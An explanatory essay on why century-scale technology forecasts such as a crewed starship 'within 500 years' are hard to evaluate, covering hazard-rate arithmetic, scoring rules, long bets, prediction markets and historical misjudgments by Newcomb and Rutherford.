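# Long-horizon technology predictions: why claims such as "within 500 years" are hard to evaluate, and what evidence they need

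## What "within 500 years" claims

A long-horizon technology prediction is a statement that some technology will exist by a date centuries away. People make such predictions about starships, thinking machines and sources of energy, often in passing and often as if the distant date made them safe. Most give an upper bound, meaning that the technology will arrive in or before a stated year. The horizon is the time between the prediction and its deadline. If the horizon is 500 years, nobody who hears the prediction will live to the deadline.

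The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level "before long, absent defeaters", defining "before long" as "within centuries". A defeater here is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. The forecast is therefore conditional on there being no defeaters. Chalmers thought that allowing centuries rather than decades made the prediction "conservative rather than radical". Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries, kept both the timescale and the condition.

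According to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks held that humanlike intelligence "may arrive by 2200". That year was Brooks's median estimate, the point at which he thought the odds were even, although "by 2200" reads like an upper bound. It came from a survey by the writer Martin Ford, who explains in his book, published by Packt, that he asked each participant for a year with at least a 50 percent probability of human-level AI. A year later, Brooks wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, "In retrospect I wish I had said 2300".

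The oldest of the three claims comes from a lecture that the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane gave in Cambridge in 1923. Haldane (1924), in *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, suggested that "four hundred years hence the power question in England may be solved" by rows of metal windmills. On windy days, surplus current would split water into hydrogen and oxygen, which engineers would liquefy and store in underground reservoirs. In calm weather, the gases would be recombined to generate electricity. Two pages later, Haldane drops the "may" and says he thinks the problem "will be solved" in some such way.

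### Five readings of one sentence

That slide from "may" to "will" is common, and it's easy to miss because one English sentence can carry all the meanings along the way. Suppose somebody says in 2026 that people will reach another star within 500 years. Spelled out, a crewed spacecraft will arrive at a star other than the Sun by 2526. The speaker could be defending any of these:

1. The laws of physics allow the voyage.
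2. People could build the ship if they put in enough effort.
3. People will make the voyage some day.
4. People will make the voyage by 2526.
5. It is almost certain that people will make the voyage by 2526.

Each line commits the speaker to more than the one above it, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

Physics is the easy part of the claim, because no law of physics forbids a ship from reaching the nearest star within 500 years. Voyager 1, an uncrewed probe that NASA launched in 1977, is already in interstellar space. *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone* (Gohd, 2026) reported that it was one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026. By NASA's count, the trip took 49 years, two months and 11 days. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light-years away, according to Popular Science's *Voyager 1 is almost one light-day from Earth*. That is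 roughly 1,530 times as far, or about 75,000 years at Voyager's pace. A ship that left today and arrived in 2526 would have to average around 150 times Voyager's present speed, which is still under one percent of the speed of light.

The answer depends on which voyage the speaker means. In his 1968 article *Interstellar Transport*, the physicist Freeman Dyson accepted Edward Purcell's demonstration that round trips to the stars in about ten years are impossible. He was interested instead in one-way journeys lasting centuries.

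Building the ship is feasible if anyone could ever do it, whatever the date. Dyson sketched two ships propelled by hydrogen bombs exploding behind them. The cautious design has a copper shell 20 kilometres across to absorb the heat, carries perhaps 20,000 people, and costs about one year of the United States' national product. Dyson thought the technology of 1968 would suffice for it, though he conceded that "nobody can be sure if our schemes were sound", since the project behind them never got the go-ahead. At 1,000 kilometres per second, this ship would take some 1,260 years to reach Proxima, so it would have had to leave in the thirteenth century to arrive by 2526. If Dyson's engineering was right, people could have built a starship in 1968, but it could not meet the deadline.

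Dyson's optimistic design is ten times faster and would cover the distance in about 126 years without stopping. His speeds count both speeding up and slowing down, so a crew that wants to stop must save half for braking, and the trip would take about 250 years.

A claim that something will happen "some day" depends on human motives as well as engineering, because somebody has to want the voyage enough to pay for it. It also gives no date, so there is no year in which a critic could call it false. Haldane remarked that even a worldwide collapse of civilisation would probably only postpone the problems that science raises by "a few thousand years". A delay that long would falsify a claim about 2526 but not a claim about "some day".

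A dated claim therefore needs a reason to think that people will have the motive and the money in time. Dyson's reason was economic growth. If the economy kept growing at 4 percent a year, it would be a thousand times larger in about 200 years, and a ship costing 100 billion dollars would feel like one costing 100 million, the price of a single Saturn V moon rocket. On that basis he predicted that the first interstellar voyages would begin in about 200 years, "barring a catastrophe". With the flight time added, a crew would arrive between 2290 and 2420, well before the deadline.

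Millis (2010), in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, reached a much less optimistic answer by calculating when humanity will have enough energy to spare. Assuming perfectly efficient propulsion, he estimated that a colony ship with no destination could launch around 2200. A small probe that reaches Alpha Centauri, the Sun's nearest neighbouring star system, and reports back within 75 years could launch around 2500. Neither mission would make the sentence about 2526 true. The colony ship need not go near a star, and the probe has no crew and, on the central estimate, would arrive after 2526. His estimates of the probe's launch date range from 2247 to 7343, depending on how fast energy production grows.

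Given that range, someone might still reasonably bet on an arrival by 2526. But to be nearly certain, meaning at least 99 percent confident, they would have to think that war, boredom, expense and engineering trouble together have at most a 1 percent chance of preventing it. Dyson writes "I predict" without giving a probability, and nothing in his argument supports one that high. Each further condition that has to hold lowers the probability.

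Careful writers also move from claims about what is possible to claims about what will happen and when. One of Chalmers's arguments for machine intelligence is that the brain is a machine, that we will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and that an emulated brain would count as AI. He argues in some detail that emulation is possible, on the grounds that a close enough simulation of the physics can reproduce any machine. He gives much less support for "before long", saying only that our understanding of biological machines is growing and that no limit is in sight. He then gets from "we could" to "we will" by definition, since a "defeater" is anything that stops systems from using the capacities they have, and he assumes there are none. All of this may be fair, but the case that emulation is possible gives little evidence about when it will happen.

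"Exist" is also ambiguous. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, a post from August 2026, Brooks complains that people jump between a laboratory demonstration, the hype around it, use at scale and a changed economy. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid demonstration, and that the technologies that reshaped the world's economy each needed over 50 years of use at scale to do so. Brooks explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he marks each date in his own forecasts as "by" or "no earlier than". The difference matters because his "no earlier than 2032" forecast for people on Mars using cargo landed there in advance will be correct even if nobody ever goes.

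### Putting a number on the deadline

To assign a probability to a claim, forecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often something has happened among comparable past cases. If engineers had proposed 40 new kinds of vehicle and built 10 of them within a century, the base rate would be 25 percent. Those 40 proposals are the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable. For the starship, one person might choose ocean voyages that no crew had made before, and another might choose large space projects that governments never funded. They will get very different base rates, and there is no rule for deciding who chose correctly.

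Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster assigns a 90 percent probability to each of a hundred statements and about ninety come true, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so a single claim about 2526 can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated.

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. It's the most useful of these ideas for a deadline, because it turns one remote date into something a person can picture for next year. Call the rate λ (lambda) and suppose that it never changes. Each year the event fails to happen with probability 1 − λ, so it fails for t years running with probability (1 − λ) multiplied by itself t times. For small λ that is very nearly exp(−λt), and the chance that the event has happened by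 year t is whatever remains:

P(by year t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

Turned round, λ = −ln(1 − P) / t. Setting t to 500 gives the yearly chance that a 500-year bound demands.

| Probability by 2526 | Hazard rate per year | Chance in each century, if not before | Year when the odds reach even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14% | 13% | 2526 |
| 90% | 0.46% | 37% | about 2176 |
| 99% | 0.92% | 60% | about 2101 |

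As the bottom row shows, anyone who is 99 percent sure of a crewed arrival by 2526, assuming a constant rate, must also give it a 60 percent chance in every century, including this one. The chance that it has already happened would pass 50 percent shortly after 2101. Many people who would say "surely within 500 years" would find those odds absurd.

The speaker could reply that the rate isn't constant, and that the chance may be tiny now and large later. That is a sensible view of starships, but for 99 percent, the yearly rates over the whole 500 years still have to add up to about 4.6, however they are spread. If the next 300 years contribute nothing, the last 200 need a rate of 2.3 percent a year, which is a 90 percent chance per century. The speaker would then have to explain what changes around 2326.

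The same arithmetic applies to dates people have given. A 2018 forecast of even odds by 2200 implies a constant rate of 0.38 percent a year and a probability of about 85 percent after 500 years. Brooks's revised date of 2300 lowers that probability to about 71 percent. Chalmers put his own credence in human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", and exactly one-half would give about 98 percent after 500 years. A forecaster can therefore expect a technology within two or three centuries and still be far from nearly certain that it will arrive within five.

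The formula can also overstate the probability, because it assumes that the event will happen eventually. P approaches 100 percent as t grows, but if there is a 5 percent chance that the thing can never be done, the total probability cannot exceed 95 percent over any horizon. Estimating λ is a harder problem when the only evidence is a record of years without success.

### When "500" means "eventually"

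Often the writer did not mean the number to be precise. Chalmers wrote that "precise values for the timeframe variables are not too important". Brooks moved his date by a century in half a sentence. Just before describing England four hundred years in the future, Haldane allowed that somebody might invent a cheap and durable storage battery "even to-morrow", which would do the same job. In each case the writer seems to be confident mainly that the technology will come, and to have added the centuries as a margin for error.

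Millis noticed a similar pattern in his own field. Dyson in 1968, Brice Cassenti in 1982 and Millis in 2010 used different methods, based on money, speed and energy, and all concluded that starflight was about two centuries off. If they had been converging on a real date, the estimated wait should have shrunk by about 40 years from 1968 to 2010. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, suspected a similar pattern in shorter-term predictions. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems unreasonable and anything later seems overconfident.

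One can test whether the number is padding by asking the speaker if "within 400 years" or "within 700 years" would have done just as well. At 99 percent confidence, those bounds require rates of 1.15 and 0.66 percent a year, so a speaker who would accept either has not worked out a rate and means "eventually".

An event is always at least as likely to happen by a later deadline as by an earlier one, which is why padding the deadline feels safe. But an event can be more likely within 500 years than by 2126 and still be unlikely by either date. The extra centuries raise the probability only if something in them could bring the event about.

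Long horizons also leave more time for things to go wrong. Suppose the starship effort has a 0.92 percent chance of succeeding each year, which gives it a 99 percent chance over 500 years. Adding a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an event that permanently ends all such efforts lowers the probability of success to about 90 percent.

In *When Is "Soon"?*, the economist Robin Hanson discusses Chalmers's "within centuries" and suggests instead comparing the time to an event with another timescale that matters. If a cancer will kill someone "soon", for example, it matters whether it will do so before a cure arrives. Haldane's four centuries look better by this standard than they first appear, because he at least tied the date to another timescale. He thought that coal and oil would run out in "a matter of centuries only", and that their exhaustion would push people to solve the power problem.

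For the starship, the 500 years must include the flight. A crew that takes 250 years to reach Proxima and stop there has to leave by about 2275, which leaves roughly 250 years to build the ship. Near-certainty of arrival by 2526 then requires a launch rate of about 1.85 percent a year starting now, or an 84 percent chance of a launch in each century, and every ship launched has to arrive.

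## Why such claims are hard to score

The starship claim could be confirmed early, but it can't be shown false until the end of 2526. If a crew reaches another star in 2400, the claim comes true that day, 126 years before the deadline. The reverse holds for the claim "not within 500 years", which a single arrival would disprove and which can't be confirmed until the deadline.

Scoring long-range forecasts early gives a distorted picture of their accuracy. A forecast is resolved when someone decides, under stated criteria, whether it came true. Suppose a historian reviews a thousand claims that some technology will arrive within 500 years, a century after they were made. If the historian counts only the resolved claims, all of them will have come true, because the failures can't be resolved until the 500 years are over. If the claims had instead been that a technology would not arrive within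 500 years, all the resolved ones would be wrong.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific statement must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. A prediction that a technology will arrive "some day" fails this test, but adding "by 2526" makes it falsifiable. The length of the wait does not affect whether a contradiction is logically possible, which is all Popper's test requires, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to learn from the result.

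People have bet money on claims that have no deadline. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) introduced Long Bets, a public register of wagers about the future, and listed its opening bets. In one, the computer scientist Danny Hillis bet $1,000 against Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft, that "The universe will eventually stop expanding." Hillis wins if the expansion ever stops. Most astrophysicists at the time would have sided with Myhrvold, but he can never be declared the winner because the expansion could still stop later.

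### What a quiet century tells

Years without success are evidence against a claim that something will happen by a deadline, though weaker evidence than one might expect. At the constant rate of 0.92 percent a year that the 99 percent claim requires, the chance of no success in the first century is exp(−0.92), or 40 percent. At a rival estimate of 0.1 percent a year, which gives the event only a 39 percent chance by the deadline, the chance of no success in the first century is exp(−0.1), or 90 percent.

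Dividing one chance by the other gives a likelihood ratio of 2.3, which means that a century without the predicted technology is only 2.3 times as probable under the rival hypothesis as under the 99 percent claim. A person who began undecided between the two would end the century giving the rival a probability of about 69 percent. A person who began at 10 to 1 for the 99 percent claim would still favour it by more than 4 to 1.

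| Years without success | Chance if the 99% claim holds | Chance at 0.1% a year | Odds for the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 100 | 40% | 90% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 200 | 16% | 82% | 5.2 to 1 |
| 300 | 6% | 74% | 12 to 1 |
| 500 | 1% | 61% | 61 to 1 |

Odds of 20 to 1 take about 365 years. The first decade, which is as much as most forecasters will wait, barely moves them.

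Even this assumes that the speaker accepts a constant rate. Someone who thinks starflight has no chance before 2326 and an excellent chance afterwards is already certain that the first century will pass without it, so a century without starflight would favour the 99 percent claim over the rival's by 1.1 to 1. A success would be much more informative. If starflight happened in 2060, that would favour a constant rate of 0.92 percent a year over 0.1 percent by about 7 to 1.

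### Grading a forecast of 99 percent

Once an outcome is known, forecasters grade a probability with a scoring rule. The Brier rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 99 percent for the starship would score (0.99 − 1)², or 0.0001, if the crew arrived and 0.9801 if it did not.

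The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The same 99 percent forecast would score 0.01 if the technology arrived in time and −ln(0.01), or 4.6, if it didn't. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. A Brier score can't exceed 1, but a forecaster who says 100 percent and is wrong gets an infinite logarithmic score.

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes 90 percent but announces 99 percent should expect a Brier score of 0.098, which is worse than the 0.090 they would expect from announcing 90 percent.

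Under any scoring rule, though, a single forecast shows little about a forecaster's skill. If the crew arrives, the person who said 99 percent scores 0.0001 and the person who said 90 percent scores 0.01, a difference of about a hundredth of a point after five centuries of waiting.

It takes many forecasts to tell whether events a forecaster rates at 99 percent happen that often or only 90 percent of the time. Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis if, under it, results at least as good as the forecaster's would have less than a 5 percent chance. If each event had a 90 percent chance, 28 straight successes would have a 5.2 percent chance and 29 would have a 4.7 percent chance, so the forecaster needs 29 in a row to reject the 90 percent figure. Even a forecaster who is right 99 percent of the time has about a one in four chance of missing at least once in 29 tries.

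Testing twenty-nine 500-year forecasts one after another would take 14,500 years. The years since 1526 make up only one 500-year window. A second window starting in 1525 would add almost no independent evidence, because it would share 499 of its 500 years with the first.

Grading 29 different forecasts over the same window instead would provide weaker evidence, because the events in that window are not independent. The steam engine made both railways and steamships possible, so a forecaster who was right about one had a much better chance of being right about the other. In the extreme case, where all 29 events happen together or not at all, a perfect run has a 90 percent chance under the critic's hypothesis, so it would be almost no evidence against that hypothesis.

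### What old forecasts leave out

Perhaps shorter forecasts from the past could be scored instead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. Existing evaluations had so many defects that Muehlhauser commissioned a new one, but its results were also hard to learn from, partly because of the way people had made the forecasts.

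Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that could beat people at chess. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made this true much earlier if "wide" means thousands of people than if it means billions. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score.

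A prediction is hard to word precisely even when it covers only a few decades. One of the first Long Bets was a $10,000 wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who said none would. In this test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to Baer and colleagues, the two men had to agree for this 27-year bet that the person could have no neural implants or genetic enhancements, and the machine no biological neurons. The claim about a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can would need similar terms, and they would have to be applied in 2526 by people who may have neural implants.

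Words also change meaning over centuries. Astronomers in 1526 counted the Moon and the Sun as planets, but not the Earth. If someone had predicted that year that people would travel to a planet within 500 years, the prediction would have come true in 1969 by the meaning of the time, but failed by today's meaning, since nobody has gone further than the Moon. In the starship claim, the ambiguous word is "crewed". A ship might arrive in 2520 carrying frozen embryos, or software copied from human brains, and both sides could claim to have won.

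One remedy is to appoint a judge who will decide later what the forecaster meant. Muehlhauser notes that this can be prohibitively expensive. A 500-year prediction would also need a long succession of judges, each interpreting the previous judge's understanding of the prediction.

Even precise forecasts can be hard to score when records are missing or inconsistent. A 1967 forecast said that about 232 million people aged 14 and over would live in the United States by 2000. The evaluators found two sources for the real figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted from age 15. A 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people was also hard to check, because the available figures skipped the year 2000 and the evaluators had to guess from the years around it. Both forecasts looked at most 33 years ahead and concerned things that governments count. With a 500-year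 forecast, an agency that carefully measures the relevant quantity today may stop doing so, or cease to exist, long before 2526.

Claims such as "within 500 years" are also hard to score because they don't include a probability. If half of someone's predictions come true, that person was well calibrated if they gave each one a 50 percent chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90 percent. Most of the old forecasters that Muehlhauser read either gave no indication of their confidence or wrote "possibly" or "likely", words that different people use for very different probabilities.

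Even a good score means little without a simple baseline for comparison. Anyone can score well by predicting that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. A fair baseline would be a poll of educated people from the same year, or a straight line drawn through the earlier data, but these are seldom available for old forecasts. In a study of political experts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by giving each question a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would stay the same, expand or contract. Random guessing would be right a third of the time on that question, which gave him a baseline for the experts' scores.

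Twenty-five years is about as long as one researcher can reasonably wait to score a forecast. Tetlock asked experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) later analysed 25-year forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997.

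Long-range forecasters also have little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range studies had gone back to check the forecasts, and few of the studies had forecasters compete on the same questions. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Long Term Forecasting*, the organisers of a more recent tournament thought that its long-range entries "read more like opinion polls" than forecasts.

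### Bets and markets

Betting is a traditional way to test whether people believe their own predictions, but it fails over 500 years because the bettors won't live to collect and interest makes the payout nearly worthless today. At 3 percent a year, one dollar grows to about 2.6 million dollars in that time, so a million dollars due in 500 years is worth about 38 cents now. If a ticket pays a million dollars in 2526 provided a crew has reached another star, somebody who is 99 percent sure of it should pay just under 38 cents for the ticket. Somebody who thinks the odds are even should pay about 19 cents, so their disagreement changes the price by only about 19 cents.

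A bet that takes a century to settle is already a poor investment. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* points out that a person who wins an even bet in 2121 has made 100 percent in a hundred years, while the same money in the stock market could easily have made 10,000 percent.

Steven Austad and Jay Olshansky, both experts on ageing, made a bet after Austad said that the first person to live to 150 was probably already alive and Olshansky disagreed. According to Fight Aging!'s *The Long Term Wager on Living to 150* (2016), each put $150 into an investment fund in September 2000, and the winner or the winner's descendants will collect in 2150. Austad wins only if the 150-year-old is of sound mind, and somebody in 2150 will have to decide what that means. Baer and colleagues reported that the pair expected the fund to grow to more than $500 million. That would require a return of about 10 percent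 a year for 150 years. At 3 percent, the original $300 would grow to about $25,000.

Long Bets hosts such wagers, holds the stakes and pays them to a charity of the winner's choice. It sets a minimum term of two years and no maximum. Business Insider found an unchallenged prediction on the site that falls due in nearly 1,000 years. Challenges are rare. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, a critical review with data from February 2017, counted 29 bets in 15 years, nine of them finished. The stakes totaled $1,041,800, including $1 million for a single ten-year bet by the investor Warren Buffett on stock market returns. Buffett did not let Long Bets hold that money, which ended up in shares of his own company.

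According to the review, almost nobody else took part because long bets return less than an index fund. The winner gets at most double the stake, plus growth at the review's generous estimate of 3 percent a year. An index fund returns around 7 percent, so a bettor who is certain to win can beat it only if the bet lasts less than about 18 years. To match the index fund over 500 years on the same assumptions, the winner would have to receive about 190 million times the stake before growth.

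Long Bets also requires even odds, so it can't test near-certainty. Two people who put the starship's probability at 60 percent and 99 percent would take the same side, so they couldn't bet against each other. The predictors presumably thought each prediction more likely than not, but they did badly even by that low standard. More than three times as many expired predictions were judged false as true in the review.

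Some bettors don't care about the return. The original Long Bets programmer, commenting on *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, observed that Buffett had bought a public test of two opposing views, which stayed in the news for more than ten years. That is a fair defence of a ten-year bet, but someone who makes a 500-year bet gets publicity without risking embarrassment, because they will die before it is settled.

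Prediction markets allow bets at various odds. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Observers read the price as a probability, so 80 cents means 80 percent. Antweiler writes in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* that such contracts rarely run beyond a year. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) worked out how waiting affects the price.

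Suppose traders want $1.10 at settlement for every $1 they put in today, and a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 80 cents. They will buy only if they think the event is more than 88 percent likely, because 80 cents now is worth 88 cents at settlement. Betting against the event costs 20 cents, which is worth 22 cents at settlement, so they will do so only if they think the event is less than 78 percent likely. Traders whose estimates fall between 78 and 88 percent stay out. Most of that range is above the current price, so the market loses more buyers than sellers and the price falls towards 50 cents. Below 50 cents, the same process pushes prices up.

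Data from the betting exchange Intrade fit this account. Across 1,787 markets, events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4 percent of the time and events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3 percent of the time. This distortion was greater for contracts with more than 100 days to run. The longest market in the data lasted 649 days.

The model also puts a ceiling on the price, since nobody will pay more than the present value of a dollar at settlement, even for a contract that is certain to pay. The ceiling is about 91 cents in the 80-cent example. The ceiling for a contract that settles in 500 years is 0.00004 cents at 3 percent interest.

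Prediction market prices can overstate the chance of events that hardly anyone expects. The large prediction market Polymarket offered a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and for months "no" traded at around 96 cents. Read as a probability, that price implies a 4 percent chance of the Second Coming within the year. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) attribute the price to the cost of locking up money. A trader who bought "no" at 96 cents would earn about 4.2 percent by waiting for the contract to pay out a dollar, much like interest. That four-cent discount is four times the gap between 99 percent and certainty, so even over one year, the price in a market like this can't show whether traders are 99 percent sure or certain.

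Gebele and Matthes estimated the return that traders demanded for waiting and corrected the prices for it. In contracts trading above 90 cents, underpricing grew with the time left to settlement, and the correction removed 48 to 88 percent of that growth. Overall Brier scores worsened from 0.032 in the last 30 days before settlement to 0.107 at more than 180 days. The correction improved the score at more than 180 days by less than 1 percent, because most of the error came from uncertainty about what would happen.

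One remedy is to pay traders interest. Antweiler proposed that the market operator invest traders' money in a diversified portfolio, and Polymarket and Kalshi now pay interest on some or all open positions. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested the idea in simulated markets with language models as traders. Lengthening the horizon from four days to two years biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, far less than earlier work had suggested. Paying interest removed about 83 percent of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17 to 62 percent.

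Paying interest on traders' money may therefore solve most of the problem for a two-year question. Over 500 years, the rate would have to match almost exactly what traders could earn elsewhere. If it fell short by a tenth of a percentage point a year, a $1 contract on an event that was sure to happen would trade at about 61 cents. Somebody would also have to look after the money. The Long Bets programmer believed that the site's longest bet ran from 2002 to 2150, and doubted that any charitable fund would agree to act as trustee for 150 years for the sake of $1,000.

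## From "possible" to "almost certain"

Anyone who calls the starship claim almost certain has to defend it with reasons available now. The usual reason is that nothing in physics forbids the voyage. But a good deal more has to go right before a crew arrives:

1. Physics allows the voyage.
2. People can find a way to build the ship.
3. Civilisation keeps its capacity for research long enough for them to do it.
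4. Somebody wants to make the voyage, can pay for it and has permission.
5. The ship arrives by the end of 2526.

The probability of the whole claim is the product of five conditional probabilities, each the chance that one item in the list holds if every item above it does. Someone who is 95 percent sure of each step should be about 77 percent sure of the whole claim (0.95 to the fifth power). At 99 percent for each step, the result is about 95 percent. Near-certainty requires about 99.8 percent at each step, or a one in 500 chance of failure at each.

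The probabilities need to be conditional because one condition can affect the chance of another. For example, funding is more likely if engineers have found a cheap design than it is on its own. Multiplying five standalone probabilities ignores this, and the result can be too high or too low. If each condition has a 95 percent chance on its own, the chance that all five hold could be as low as 75 percent, if no two failures ever coincide, or as high as 95 percent, if they always do. It can't reach 99 percent, because the whole claim can't be more probable than its least probable condition.

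A sceptic can also abuse the method by adding steps. If the sceptic splits "build the ship" into an engine, a shield, life support and brakes, and gives each a 95 percent chance, the total falls to 66 percent without any new evidence. If 95 percent was right for the whole ship, the four parts should average about 98.7 percent. The calculation is most useful for showing which steps a speaker has argued for. People who say "surely within 500 years" have usually argued only that the outcome is physically possible.

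### Evidence that a thing can be built

A working example in nature proves that physics allows whatever the example does. People used to argue that flying machines were possible because birds fly, but the astronomer Simon Newcomb thought the argument weak. He was writing after a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, failed in 1903. Newcomb (1906), in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, pointed out that a bird carries no passenger. A pilot would add about 150 pounds of dead weight, and Newcomb believed that a man was heavier than any bird that flies. Birds also have muscles and nerves, which engineers would have to replace with steam engines and batteries. Newcomb was wrong about flying machines, but he was right that a bird doesn't show that a person can fly.

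The evidence is better for a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can than for the starship, because the human brain already does that work, while no known creature travels between stars. The remaining doubt is whether anything other than living tissue could do it. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, the physicist David Deutsch argued that a computer could. He relied on the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with the right program can imitate any physical process as finely as anyone likes, "provided it is given enough time and memory". That condition leaves open whether the computer would be affordable or fast enough to be useful.

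Calculation can take the place of an example. The engineer Eric Drexler called the use of simulation and established physical laws to study machines that nobody can build yet "theoretical applied science". *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) calls it arguably the best method for judging whether an imagined technology is feasible, though it won't always give a definite answer. Dyson's starship designs are calculations of this kind. An engineer can learn from them how a finished ship would perform, but much less about how to get from today's factories to the ship.

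A 1922 calculation by the chemist Francis Aston shows both the strength and the limits of the method. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes how he compared the weights of atoms. Four hydrogen atoms weigh slightly more than one helium atom, so turning hydrogen into helium must destroy some matter and release energy. Aston worked out that the hydrogen in a pint of water would drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed. He was right that atoms held that much energy, but he had no way to release it. Twenty years later, engineers released atomic energy on a large scale by splitting uranium, which nobody in 1922 knew was possible.

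A small working model is usually stronger evidence than either, because building it means solving problems that a calculation can leave out. But a design that works at a small scale may fail at full size. Newcomb imagined an inventor whose flying machine fits in a watch case and can carry a button. If the inventor doubles every dimension, the machine has eight times the weight but only four times the wing surface, so each square inch of wing has to hold up twice as much. After enough doublings, the machine can't lift itself. Langley's results seemed to support this argument. His unpiloted steam model flew more than half a mile in 1896, but his full-sized version crashed twice in 1903.

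Voyager 1 is the closest thing to a working model of the starship. It shows that a machine can leave the solar system and keep working for decades. A crewed ship that makes the trip in 250 years would have to average about 300 times Voyager's speed and keep people alive all the way. Those two requirements, which Voyager did not have to meet, account for most of the difficulty.

### When experts say "impossible"

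Newcomb went from doubt to concluding that "no possible combination of known substances, known forms of machinery" and known forces would carry people long distances through the air. He thought this was as fully demonstrated as any physical fact could be. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903. By October 1905 they had covered 24 miles in a single flight, using wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all of which were known. Newcomb's book, published in 1906, still included this claim.

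Newcomb's scaling law was correct, but he applied it to machines that differed only in size. The inventor Alexander Graham Bell had already told him that designers could avoid the law's limit by changing the design, and Newcomb conceded this but continued with his argument. Earlier in the same essay, he had also explained that a wing can carry any weight if it moves fast enough. Lift rises with the square of speed, so a machine of twice the size can stay up by flying about 41 percent faster, which takes roughly 41 percent more power for each pound of weight. The law therefore meant that piloted flight needed a better engine, though it had seemed to rule such flight out.

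The physicist Ernest Rutherford made a similar mistake about atomic energy at a meeting in Leicester in September 1933. Two of his colleagues had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that accelerating them all took far more energy than the splits released. *The Times*, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported that Rutherford called the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked to it for power was talking moonshine.

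How wrong Rutherford was depends on which report one reads. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s account of the meeting, says he dismissed all hopes of power from transmutation as "the merest moonshine". In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he was speaking only of "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. With that qualification he was right, because no power station has ever worked by firing protons at lithium.

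Physicists eventually released the energy using the neutron, which James Chadwick had identified in Rutherford's laboratory the year before the speech. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. Rutherford's talk covered the neutron as a powerful research tool, according to *Atomic Transmutation*, but he did not consider it a way to produce power. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of an element whose atoms would each absorb one neutron and release two. Those two could split two more atoms, so the reaction would sustain itself. Physicists in Chicago achieved this with uranium in December 1942, nine years after the speech. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford saw the possibility and played it down on purpose because he feared a terrible weapon, in which case his statement was not a real forecast.

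Rutherford had earlier given a friend a different argument about splitting atoms. The planet was so old that "if it had been feasible it should have happened long ago." Absence from nature is weak evidence of impossibility, since people have built many things that nature never produced, such as bicycles. Fission had also occurred naturally. In 1972, French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had worked as natural reactors about two billion years ago.

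The case against perpetual motion is much stronger. A machine that ran forever and did useful work would have to return to its starting state after each cycle, having given out energy without taking any in. That would violate conservation of energy. The argument doesn't depend on the machine's parts or fuel, so a new design can't get around it.

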